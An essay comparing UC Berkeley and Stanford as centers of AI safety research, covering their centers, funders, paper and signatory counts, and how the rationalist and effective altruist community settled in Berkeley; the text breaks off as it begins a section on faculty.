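# Why Berkeley rather than Stanford became the academic center of Bay Area AI safety

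## The two universities and the question

The University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University are the two leading research universities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and both have for decades been among the strongest places in the world to study artificial intelligence. People who worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction tend to see Berkeley as the academic center for that concern, while Stanford is better known for work on AI governance and for measuring how much developers disclose about their models.

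The contrast is a little odd, because Stanford has had a famous AI laboratory since the early 1960s and sits in the middle of Silicon Valley. Berkeley's best-known safety researcher, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took his doctorate at Stanford in 1986, according to the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he leads. It is hard to say how real the difference is or what produced it, because people use "AI safety" loosely and "Berkeley" almost as loosely.

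### What AI safety covers

In the broad sense, AI safety is all research on making AI systems reliable, secure, fair and harmless. Much of it concerns systems that already exist. The Stanford Center for AI Safety works on AI safety in this sense. Its *Executive Overview* (2026) covers self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids, along with large language models. One of the center's main methods is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. The center's affiliates include a psychiatrist who develops mental health safety tests for chatbots.

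Existential risk, a much narrower subject, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, in this case because of advanced AI. The argument for taking it seriously starts from what CHAI's *About* page calls the "problem of control". AI researchers design machines to achieve objectives. In the long run those machines will probably outdo people across a wide range of objectives, and people will not be able to predict the solutions they find. Some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. This argument explains why some researchers want to work on the problem before the machines exist, though someone can accept every step and still think the danger is remote or that ordinary engineering will deal with it as it comes up.

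Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people actually want. When CHAI opened, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described the center's subject as training AI systems to understand what a human really wants, instead of relying only on their initial programming. Many researchers came to alignment through existential risk, since the standard example of how control could fail is a very capable machine with the wrong goal. Alignment is now also ordinary product work, because a company that sells a chatbot needs it to do what customers mean, whether or not its staff worry about extinction.

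Which campus leads therefore depends on what counts as AI safety. Stanford is at least a serious rival if the term covers every paper on robustness, fairness and verification. Berkeley looks well ahead in alignment research motivated by existential risk, though publication counts vary a good deal with the definition used.

The two universities differ in emphasis, but their concerns overlap. Clark Barrett, a co-director of the Stanford center, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* profile that existential risk is one of the aspects of AI safety the center cares about. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, had asked him why the subject mattered, so his answer shows sympathy more than it shows a research program. At Berkeley, Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, counted recommender systems among CHAI's research topics because they were already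 causing preventable harm.

### Two movements and a funder

Much of the early concern about AI and extinction came from outside universities. The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his website LessWrong, which he started in February 2009, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. Its members wanted to reason more clearly and correct for their own biases, and many of them took AI risk seriously years before most academics did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit independent of any university, recruited through the site. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

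Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Only part of it prioritizes AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed EA's focus areas as poverty reduction, animal suffering, the long-term future and work on the movement itself. He placed AI safety under the long-term future.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI risk work discussed in this report. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year.

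These circles overlap heavily. By the time of that announcement, Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy. Careers like his make it hard to separate the community's influence from that of money.

### The campus bodies and their dates

Most people who say "Berkeley AI safety" mean CHAI, at least on campus. CHAI launched on August 29, 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), with most of its founding money from Open Philanthropy. In a later progress report, CHAI (2022) said it aims to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems" that humans can keep under control even when the systems match or exceed human decision-making. CHAI also has branches at the University of Michigan and Cornell, so not all of its work comes from Berkeley.

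CHAI is part of a much larger group, the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR), which was operating under that name by 2017. In 2020 BAIR had over 30 faculty and 200 graduate students and postdocs. It does fundamental research in computer vision, machine learning, language, planning and robotics. AIhub's *BAIR blog* page lists "human-compatible AI" as one of several themes that cut across those areas, and AI safety was one of many fields listed when BAIR (2026) presented its graduating doctoral students. Most AI research at Berkeley is not about safety.

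Some of the interest in AI safety also comes from outside computer science. Will Fithian, a statistician, and Wes Holliday, a philosopher, organize Berkeley AI Risk, a discussion group for faculty and students. The group discusses questions such as how to prevent the gradual disempowerment of humans as AI systems take over more roles in society.

Stanford has more bodies, and their names are easy to confuse. The oldest of those that matter here is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which has no connection with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Accounts differ on whether it began in 2018 or 2019. *Timeline of AI safety* gives no launch announcement, but the oldest archived copy of the center's website dates from October 25, 2018. *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Stanford's own announcement by Adams, listed the center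 as an existing partner before that institute opened in March 2019. So 2018 is the better date, though the center may have begun earlier. An early membership brochure from the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed four professors, who specialized in verification, decision-making under uncertainty and robots that interact with people. By February 2026 the center had more than 16 affiliated faculty in seven departments.

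The institute that Adams announced, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), launched on March 18, 2019. Its founding directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, had conceived it in 2016, according to The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019). Its mission is to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition", and it opened with 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools. Possible harms were on the program from the start, and Axios' *AI's uneasy coming of age* (2019) described a launch day full of anxiety about where AI might lead. But HAI is not mainly a safety institute, and it resembles CHAI mostly in name. *Timeline of AI safety* treats the Stanford Center for AI Safety as CHAI's nearest counterpart. That is partly fair, but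 the two are not a close match, because the Stanford center began with the verification of software and autonomous vehicles, while CHAI began with the control of machines more capable than people.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched on May 15, 2020, to involve students and professors in preventing catastrophes that could destroy civilization or the human species. It grew out of a course on human extinction and an alliance that included the local effective altruism group, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Its leaders were Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had spent 30 years working on climate change. The course covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and plague, and climate change was the most common topic in the first student proposals for summer projects. So AI was not central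 even to Stanford's initiative on existential risk. The initiative is still active, and it gave the first talk on its 2026 symposium program to Russell, from Berkeley.

The last of the group is the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Stanford HAI announced it on August 18, 2021, in *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. Foundation models, a term coined at Stanford, are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. CRFM's purpose is to study and build these models, partly because the means of training them had become concentrated in a few companies. Its *About Us* page now lists transparency and help for governments among its concerns, and much of Stanford's reputation in AI governance comes from that work.

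Berkeley's center was founded about two years before the first of these Stanford bodies and nearly four years before SERI. That is suggestive, but a founding date only marks when an organization got funding and a name. Stanford was already hosting the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series of reports on AI's effects on society that began in 2014.

### The bay, the campus and the city

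Berkeley is on the east side of San Francisco Bay, and Stanford is on the peninsula to the southwest, next to Palo Alto. The campuses are about 30 miles apart, or about 40 by road. The drive takes roughly an hour in light traffic and much longer in heavy traffic. Public transport takes closer to two hours and requires a change of trains. People do make the trip for a talk, but few would want to make it every day, so students at one university do not casually attend the weekly seminars and dinners around the other.

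OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is less than half an hour by train from downtown Berkeley and about an hour from Palo Alto. Google, in Mountain View, and Meta, in Menlo Park, are only a few miles from Stanford, as are many of the venture capital firms that finance startups. Which university is closer to the AI industry depends on the company, but Berkeley is closer to the two that have talked most about existential risk.

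"Berkeley" can mean the city or the university. Many independent safety organizations have offices in the city, including MIRI; METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own; and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. None of them is part of the university, and a researcher who says "I'm moving to Berkeley to work on alignment" may never visit the campus. Because of the shared name, people can still credit the university with these organizations. Stanford doesn't get the same credit for nonprofits in Palo Alto, since its name refers only to the university.

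The two Berkeleys, campus and city, overlap. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent charity, despite a name that suggests a university center. It began around April 2017 to support university researchers on existential risk. CHAI's staff page lists Russell's assistant as a BERI employee working at CHAI. Andrew Critch, BERI's first leader, has ties to both Berkeleys, with a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics and a past research post at MIRI. In the fall of 2018, Critch and Russell taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every area. Critch later combined a part-time post at CHAI with running a company, Encultured AI.

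The distinction between the university and the city still holds, despite such awkward cases. A paper by a CHAI doctoral student is evidence about the university, while one from Redwood Research is evidence about the city unless someone can show that the university helped produce it.

### Four proposed causes

People usually attribute the difference to where the rationalist and effective altruist community settled, what the faculty chose to study, where philanthropic money went first, or how close each university is to startups and industry. These explanations can all be true, and the factors probably reinforced one another, but the explanations lead to different expectations.

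If the community was the main cause, the safety organizations should cluster in the city of Berkeley, and the community should have been there before CHAI opened. Newcomers should cite friends, housing and colleagues more than the university as reasons for moving. Stanford students who became interested in AI safety should also end up in Berkeley. UC Berkeley might have only a modest lead over Stanford if the independent organizations are not counted.

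If the gap instead came from a few faculty members' choices about what to study, the work at Berkeley should be concentrated in their groups, and their papers and talks should show an interest in it from before the large grants. Without those groups, most of Berkeley's lead should disappear. Stanford should have researchers of similar ability and means who preferred other problems.

If early grants made the difference, Berkeley's output should have risen after they arrived, and Stanford groups that received similar sums for similar work should have grown in much the same way. But funders look for people who are already interested, so a center that grew after a grant might have grown without it because the professor would have found another donor. Evidence of what the researchers were doing before the grant, and of who else asked for money and was turned down, would help separate these explanations.

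The industry explanation holds that Stanford's closeness to startups and large companies drew its faculty and students toward products and problems that companies will pay to solve, while Berkeley's researchers had more room for a speculative subject with no customers. This can explain why existential risk took hold at Berkeley and not at Stanford only if the two universities' commercial ties differ substantially, with Stanford's AI faculty founding companies and taking corporate money at a much higher rate than Berkeley's.

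## How large Berkeley's lead is, and by which measure

Berkeley's lead over Stanford is mostly an impression, and the numbers support it only in part. Berkeley leads in counts of AI professors who publicly treat extinction as a serious risk, but Stanford does as well or better in counts of papers on AI safety in the broad sense. The impression is familiar enough that a Stanford student organizer has said Stanford lagged behind Berkeley.

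### Papers in the broad sense

The largest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For 2019 to 2024, ETO found 445 AI safety articles with at least one Stanford author and 412 with at least one Berkeley author, so Stanford is ahead by 8%. Stanford ranks fifth and Berkeley sixth among all organizations, behind organizations such as Carnegie Mellon, which has 646 articles.

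Berkeley's articles average 84.4 citations each, about 19% more than Stanford's 71.1, which gives Berkeley more total citations from fewer articles. ETO also counts highly cited articles, the 10% with the most citations in each year. Stanford has 93 of these and Berkeley has 87, about 21% of each university's articles, so a paper from one campus is no more likely to reach the top tenth than a paper from the other. Most of Berkeley's lead in total citations comes from its highly cited articles, which average 295 citations each, compared with 246.1 for Stanford's. A few very popular papers can change such an average a lot, so this is weak evidence that Berkeley's safety research is more influential in general.

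According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO credits a university with a whole article if at least one author is affiliated with it. A paper by one Berkeley student and nine company researchers counts the same as a paper written entirely at Berkeley, and a paper by researchers from both Berkeley and Stanford adds one to each university's total. Work from the independent organizations in the city of Berkeley counts toward the university's total only if a co-author lists the university as an affiliation.

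A gap of 33 articles is also small compared with the likely errors. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that staff first sorted a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules for recognizing safety articles from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. They used those rules to label a larger set, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that the totals are estimates. The errors in the two campuses' counts probably cancel out to some extent. Still, small differences in rank don't mean much, since Stanford was one of the three largest producers in the data for 2018 to 2023 but fifth in the data for 2019 to 2024.

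### Why the broad definition hides the difference

ETO's definition matters more than the errors. It covers research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. That includes alignment, but also explainability, biased training data, software testing and user training. A paper on a credit-scoring algorithm that discriminates by race counts as much as a paper on keeping control of machines more capable than people.

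Much of the research counted as AI safety can have little to do with extinction, as an earlier map of the field shows. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used citation links to sort papers into clusters and identified eight with a lot of work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. Of the 15,197 papers in those eight clusters, 4,406 were in one that dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph of a dog altered slightly so that software classifies it as an ostrich. The three clusters closest to CHAI's subject were on reward learning, in which a machine has to learn what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. Together they had about 4,000 papers. Papers on the less technical side of AI safety and on the future of AI formed a separate cluster,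 which the paper covers in an appendix. A university could be far ahead in reward learning, or in work on long-term risk, and still trail in the total because it published less on adversarial examples.

ETO's definition also ordinarily excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or set out questions for later research are less likely to qualify. A good deal of writing about existential risk takes those forms because the machines it concerns don't exist yet. Most public policy research doesn't qualify either, so part of Stanford's work on governance is probably missing too. ETO cautions that its figures may not describe the research that readers concerned mainly with longer-term issues have in mind. The near tie between the campuses is therefore decent evidence about AI safety in the broad sense but very little evidence about existential risk research.

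### Narrower counts of papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, divided safety research more finely. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies and six universities, including Stanford and Berkeley. A keyword search and then a check by a language model reduced these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model also read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of eight categories:

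- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at a university, the university gets half the paper and half its citations. This is fairer than ETO's rule when papers have dozens of authors. They count each author for only one institution, choosing one of their eleven wherever possible. Someone who listed both UC Berkeley and a nonprofit in the city would count entirely for the university, which should raise Berkeley's total if it has any effect.

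Even so, Stanford produced about twice as much generative AI research, with 828 papers to Berkeley's 421 and 19,701 citations to 9,705. Citations per paper were almost identical, at 24 and 23. Only about 12% of the papers across the six universities were about safety. If that rate held at both campuses, Stanford would have roughly 100 safety papers and Berkeley 50. To match Stanford's count, Berkeley would have to devote twice as large a share of its papers to safety as Stanford did. It may have done so, but the overall totals can't show it.

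The written findings on the eight categories mainly compare universities as a group with companies. Ethics and bias accounted for a much larger share of influence at universities than at companies, whose influence came mostly from alignment and testing. Even a lead in the alignment category would not prove a lead in AI safety, because the category includes work on making chatbots more helpful.

Strauss and colleagues also name both CHAI and HAI as centers through which ideas about existential risk spread into universities, which, if true, would make the two campuses more alike than people assume. However, in the note to this claim, they discuss Russell's work at CHAI and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford but mention nobody at HAI.

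*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong, used a definition closer to the narrow sense. It covered every paper accepted at three major machine learning conferences since 2019 and counted safety separately from fairness, truthfulness and general reliability. It classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety research. The team then checked those papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, so its ranking is not a ranking of whole universities. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, came first with 48 papers. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to an organization or funder on the list, which suggests that most conference work on safety now comes from researchers outside the established safety groups.

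Counting conference papers also leaves out a lot, because much safety research, as the team points out, appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about controlling untrustworthy models, which is Redwood Research's specialty.

### Professors who take extinction seriously

Counting people avoids some of these problems, because a professor who signs a statement about extinction has addressed existential risk specifically. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The published list gives each signatory's position and labels nearly all of them either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The counts here use the October 2024 version of the list and include everyone with a professorship at Berkeley or Stanford,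 from assistant to emeritus.

On that basis Stanford has 11 signatories and Berkeley has 8. But most of the Stanford professors work outside AI, including two physicists, a political scientist, a psychologist and Stephen Luby, the epidemiologist who helped lead SERI. Berkeley has four professors with the "AI Scientists" label: Russell, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Stanford has two, Diyi Yang and the emeritus professor Jean-Claude Latombe.

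The second list comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which had 64 faculty members in November 2026. Three were at Berkeley (Dragan, Russell and Steinhardt) and one was at Stanford (Clark Barrett).

| Way of counting | Stanford | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Professors who signed the 2023 statement | 11 | 8 |
| Signatories, leaving out emeritus professors | 8 | 7 |
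| Signatories with the "AI Scientists" label | 2 | 4 |
| "AI Scientists", leaving out emeritus professors | 1 | 4 |
| Faculty in the Future of Life Institute community | 1 | 3 |
| Professors on both lists | 0 | 3 |

The list's categories affect the result. It puts Mehran Sahami, whom it gives as chair of computer science at Stanford, under "Other Notable Figures". In a count of computer scientists, Berkeley would lead by only four to three. Including people without professorships also changes the overall totals. Stanford then gains Peter Norvig, an education fellow, while Berkeley gains Andrew Critch, the writer Brian Christian and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, which makes the totals nearly even at 12 to 11.

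Signing a one-sentence statement takes little effort, and someone can think extinction deserves attention but work only on other things, as most of the physicists presumably do. A missing name is also hard to interpret, since the person may have disliked the wording or never seen the statement.

Joining the community is a somewhat better sign of research interest, because professors have to apply. Members can get funding for graduate students and postdocs, so professors who want that money will tend to be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute site lists the relevant interest of Barrett, Stanford's one member, as techniques for understanding and explaining complex AI systems, which he believes will also be crucial for reducing existential risk. This is close to the general reliability work of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so he is on the list partly because methods for making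 ordinary systems dependable might also work for more dangerous ones. Berkeley doesn't lead this list internationally either, as Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have four members each.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban, described in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. This is a stronger test of opinion than the 2023 statement because it asks for much more, and a professor could easily sign one and refuse the other. Russell signed it. In a newsletter reporting almost 65,000 signatures, the institute named four scientists and AI experts as examples, and Russell was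 the only one from either university. The institute picked those names for publicity, so they show that Berkeley has the more prominent supporter, but not how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

Berkeley has about two or three more AI professors than Stanford who have publicly connected themselves with existential risk. The ratio looks large, at three or four to one excluding emeritus professors, but a single appointment or departure could change it substantially. A few professors can still matter a lot to a field this small, because each trains students and gives newcomers someone to work with. Berkeley has no comparable lead in AI safety as a whole, where Stanford publishes slightly more and Berkeley gets about a fifth more citations per article. The difference to explain on campus is why a handful of Berkeley's AI faculty took up existential risk when hardly any of Stanford's did.

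## How the rationalist and effective altruist community came to settle in Berkeley

The community now associated with Berkeley spent its first years in the Bay Area closer to Stanford. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, came to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began moving to Berkeley only at the end of 2010. Because both universities have had the same organization nearby at different times, the history is a rough test of how much the community's location mattered.

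### The Silicon Valley years

The institute started in 2000 and was based near Atlanta until February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After moving to the Bay Area, it listed only three people there, including Yudkowsky, its research fellow. In a notice that LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* quotes, the institute explained that it wanted to stay in better contact with donors and to find staff and collaborators, but it didn't mention either university.

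The institute soon attracted a major donor. In December 2005 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began matching donations to it up to a total of $100,000, and two months later he joined its board of advisors. According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015. The timing fits the plan, though he might have given just as much to an institute in Atlanta, since a wealthy donor can easily travel.

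Stanford was involved early. The institute gave a presentation there on AI and existential risk in 2005. On May 13, 2006, Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about language and intelligence in people and machines, hosted the first Singularity Summit. The "singularity" meant the creation of AI far more capable than people and the upheaval that would follow. The summit was free to the public, and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, urged people to reserve seats quickly. The speakers included Yudkowsky, Thiel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory. One sponsor was the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen had founded in 2004 to spread awareness of how new technologies might affect humanity.

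But Todd Davies, the program's associate director, presented the summit as a public discussion of a controversial idea that some people welcomed and others thought unlikely or dangerous. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, but Thrun spoke on self-driving cars, according to the list of talks on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. Thrun's team had recently won a $2 million robot race, and his appearance alongside Yudkowsky did not mean he shared Yudkowsky's views. The next two summits took place elsewhere in the Bay Area, and later ones alternated between New York and the Bay Area. No research group on the subject formed at Stanford as a result.

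### The move across the bay

In 2009 the institute started a Visiting Fellows Program. The program occupied a house in Santa Clara, about 15 miles from Stanford, until November 2010, when Jasen (2010), in *Bye Bye Benton*, announced a move to a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley." Around the turn of the year the fellows were still in temporary quarters, according to a reply to the forum post *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*.

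Jasen's only stated reasons were size and permanence, which a house in San Jose could also have offered. There is decent evidence that people in the community already had friends in Berkeley. The organizer Lucas Sloan wrote in *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community* in March 2011 that he had been running LessWrong meetups in Berkeley for about eight months. They therefore began around July 2010, before the fellows left Santa Clara, so the fellows had a group to join when they arrived. Seven people came to the first meetup and about 40 to a recent one. Some of the 40 were probably fellows who had just arrived, so the move may explain part of the growth. Sloan was also among those who asked for a ride down to the farewell party when Jasen announced it.

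Public transport may have mattered too. Downtown Berkeley has a station on BART, the regional rail system, which didn't reach Santa Clara County, where Stanford is, until 2020. When someone offered to host meetups in San Francisco, one person replied to Sloan's post that anything more than an easy walk from a BART station would put them off. *Berkeley visit report* (2012), written by a visitor who met staff from the institute there, also praised the connections to San Francisco.

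Rent is a weaker explanation. The fellows left Santa Clara in 2010, so high rents in San Francisco explain little about why the program moved. They might explain why later arrivals chose Berkeley over San Francisco. In September 2013 KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, published one startup's reasons for choosing Berkeley, and the first was cost, since rents in San Francisco had risen 50% in three years.

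Jasen's announcement didn't mention the university, but MIRI did when it moved again in 2013. MIRI had been sharing a small office on the outskirts of Berkeley with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an offshoot that runs workshops on clear thinking. At the end of June, the two organizations took over a floor of a downtown building half a block from the BART station and two blocks from campus. MIRI told its supporters that the move would make it easier to network with Berkeley's professors and students, and that the university ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic.

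MIRI's interest in logic was reasonable, because in April 2013 it had announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for AI that is reliably good for people. It was also running week-long workshops on logic and probability, and the third began on July 8, about a week after the move. But MIRI praised Berkeley's mathematicians and didn't mention the university's AI researchers, although CHAI, which opened three years later, came out of computer science. Being two blocks away made contact easier, but students still had to arrange it, because MIRI's staff kept irregular hours and it asked people not to drop in.

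### How the settlement fed on itself

It was mainly rationalists who chose Berkeley, while effective altruist organizations were more scattered. GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, had moved from New York to San Francisco by February 2013. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, decided in 2016 to move to the Bay Area and left for Britain in 2019, according to LessWrong. The two movements overlapped most in Berkeley because that was where people who cared about both AI and effective altruism could find jobs.

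CFAR brought in many of the newcomers. Some people who came from elsewhere for its workshops later moved to the Bay Area. In its 2017 impact report, CFAR found that moving there because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased, though the move itself may not have caused the increase.

People already set on working in AI safety had more reason to move, but CFAR still seems to have attracted people who went on to work in the field.

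Many of them lived together once they arrived. By 2017 some were trying to gather the community around Ward Street in Berkeley, where a three-bedroom house rented for $4,100 a month. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a MIRI employee who writes as mingyuan (2020) counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. If each house held five people and half the community lived in group houses, the total would be 380. Mingyuan's rough estimate was at least 400, which is a lot of people to have within reach of one campus.

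With numbers like these, people can easily change jobs without changing friends. Mingyuan had worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organizations, as had Oliver Habryka, who started the current version of LessWrong. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there. He thought he probably wouldn't have restarted the site if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially. So the early organizations attracted people who founded more organizations, which attracted more people.

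The pandemic gave the community a chance to leave Berkeley. Leases ended, work went remote, and most of the group houses that mingyuan knew of moved or dissolved. In September 2020, mingyuan asked in *The rationalist community's location problem* whether the community should use the opportunity to go somewhere better. People complained about rent, wildfires and crime, and suggested places ranging from Oxford to a private island. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was very seriously considering a move, most likely to Canada. By November, MIRI's main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire.

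Mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. Mingyuan would have preferred Oxford but recommended staying, because moving might destroy the community. One argument for staying was that talented people kept arriving in the area for technology jobs and to study at UC Berkeley. Yet mingyuan thought MIRI and a sizable group could probably move to the South Bay without much disruption. By 2020, Berkeley's main attraction was the other members of the community, and the university was an added benefit.

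MIRI stayed in Berkeley, which also attracted people from elsewhere in the Bay Area. In 2011 the community had announced weekly meetups in both Berkeley and Mountain View, near Stanford, starting in the same week. In *PSA*, maia (2023), a former San Francisco resident, warned newcomers that the community was really in Berkeley and Oakland. People moved there from the East Coast and even from San Francisco, where a 45-minute train ride was enough to keep them away from events. One reply described the South Bay as nearly empty of interesting people, which is only one person's complaint but fits the other accounts. Stanford students who wanted to spend time with the community increasingly had to cross the bay.

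The offices have also grown. Constellation, a shared workspace that Redwood Research set up downtown near the campus, has housed staff from several safety organizations and runs a visiting fellows program. In September 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* that it had finished renovating a seven-building venue. It charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects it considered good for the world. A researcher can now spend a whole career at these offices and events without needing the university.

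### What a community nearby can do for a university

A professor starting a group on the control of advanced AI needs students who care about the subject, and in Berkeley some will already know it from a dinner or meetup. Outside researchers work close enough to come in for a seminar. Interns can find rooms in group houses, which matters in an expensive city, and graduates can take jobs nearby and keep working with the group. These advantages make a new group easier to run and more attractive to join, even if they don't affect what the professor believes.

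Casual contacts like these leave few records, so it is hard to say how much CHAI gained from them. Some of the people are easier to trace, such as Critch, who has had ties to both MIRI and CHAI. He founded BERI, whose work for CHAI is the best-documented link between the community and the university.

BERI exists because universities are often slow to spend money on anything unusual. A professor with a grant may have to wait for the administration to create a post, advertise it and approve the hire. BERI is outside the university, so it can hire someone directly and have that person work with the professor's group. In its 2017 grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy gave this as its main reason for supporting BERI. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and events, and was considering hiring engineers, software developers and illustrators.

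Open Philanthropy gave $403,890 for this work in July 2017. In January 2019 it added $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for the collaboration, after talking to professors and students and concluding that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. By then BERI's support had grown from help with things like a website to supplying people to do research. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, another $705,000 followed in November 2019 to pay for a year of machine learning researchers and two years of other support. The three grants total about $1.36 million.

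Much of BERI's money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom the community already knew. He had helped match donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2010 to 2011, when the fellows were moving to Berkeley. By July 2022 he had given BERI more than $7 million, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Those totals also cover BERI's work with other groups, so CHAI received only part of the money.

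There are two reasons not to credit all this to location. First, BERI started after CHAI had opened, so it can help explain how the center grew but not why it exists. Second, BERI can help researchers elsewhere. It has supported groups at Oxford and MIT as well as Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, and it later set up a program through which university researchers could apply for help that Open Philanthropy described as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". A Stanford professor could have used such help too. Berkeley's advantage was probably that BERI's founder already knew the people at CHAI and built the charity around their needs.

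Stanford had some of the same channels. In the Silicon Valley years it had visiting speakers, a sympathetic student group and an academic program willing to host a summit. Later its effective altruism group helped create SERI. But Stanford had no equivalent of CHAI in those early years, so a student who left the summit wanting to work on AI safety had no obvious professor to ask. BERI's kind of help would have been little use without a research group to receive it.

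### Which drew which

The dates don't fit very well with the simplest explanation, that the rationalists moved to Berkeley and persuaded the faculty. In December 2009, Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the first edition to discuss Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Timelines shows that this was almost a year before the fellows left Santa Clara, so at least one of them had come across these ideas while the institute was still in the South Bay. It may have been Norvig, who had spoken at the 2007 summit. Either way, Russell could have learned about MIRI's arguments without MIRI being two blocks from campus.

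There is even less evidence that Russell or Berkeley's other AI faculty drew the community across the bay. The fellows moved nearly six years before CHAI opened, and when MIRI did name the university as an attraction, it meant the mathematicians. Students and professors were a reason to prefer one Berkeley office to another, and later a reason to stay.

The Singularity Institute was on Stanford's side of the bay for almost six years before it moved to Berkeley, and the community was in Berkeley for almost six years before CHAI opened. Only the second period ended with a university center, which counts against the idea that being near a university is enough. But the two periods are hard to compare. LessWrong didn't exist for most of the first, and the community was much smaller. AI was also far less impressive in 2006 than in 2016, so the same arguments would have sounded stranger to a professor.

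The community's choice of Berkeley still had large effects. Someone replied to mingyuan in 2020 that if MIRI had always been in Oxford, the Bay Area would still have had a rationalist community, but perhaps in San Francisco. That seems plausible. Russell could still have opened a center at Berkeley, since he already knew the arguments, but his students would have had fewer colleagues within walking distance and the city would have had fewer safety organizations. The community's location explains the off-campus part of Berkeley AI safety quite well. On campus, it probably helped CHAI recruit and grow, but Russell had already decided that the subject was worth his time.

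## What Berkeley's faculty chose to study

Dated records show that Stuart Russell was worried about advanced AI well over a year before anyone paid him to work on it. It is harder to say how much of Berkeley's reputation depends on him, because the three other professors most often mentioned, Jacob Steinhardt, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, came to the subject in different ways.

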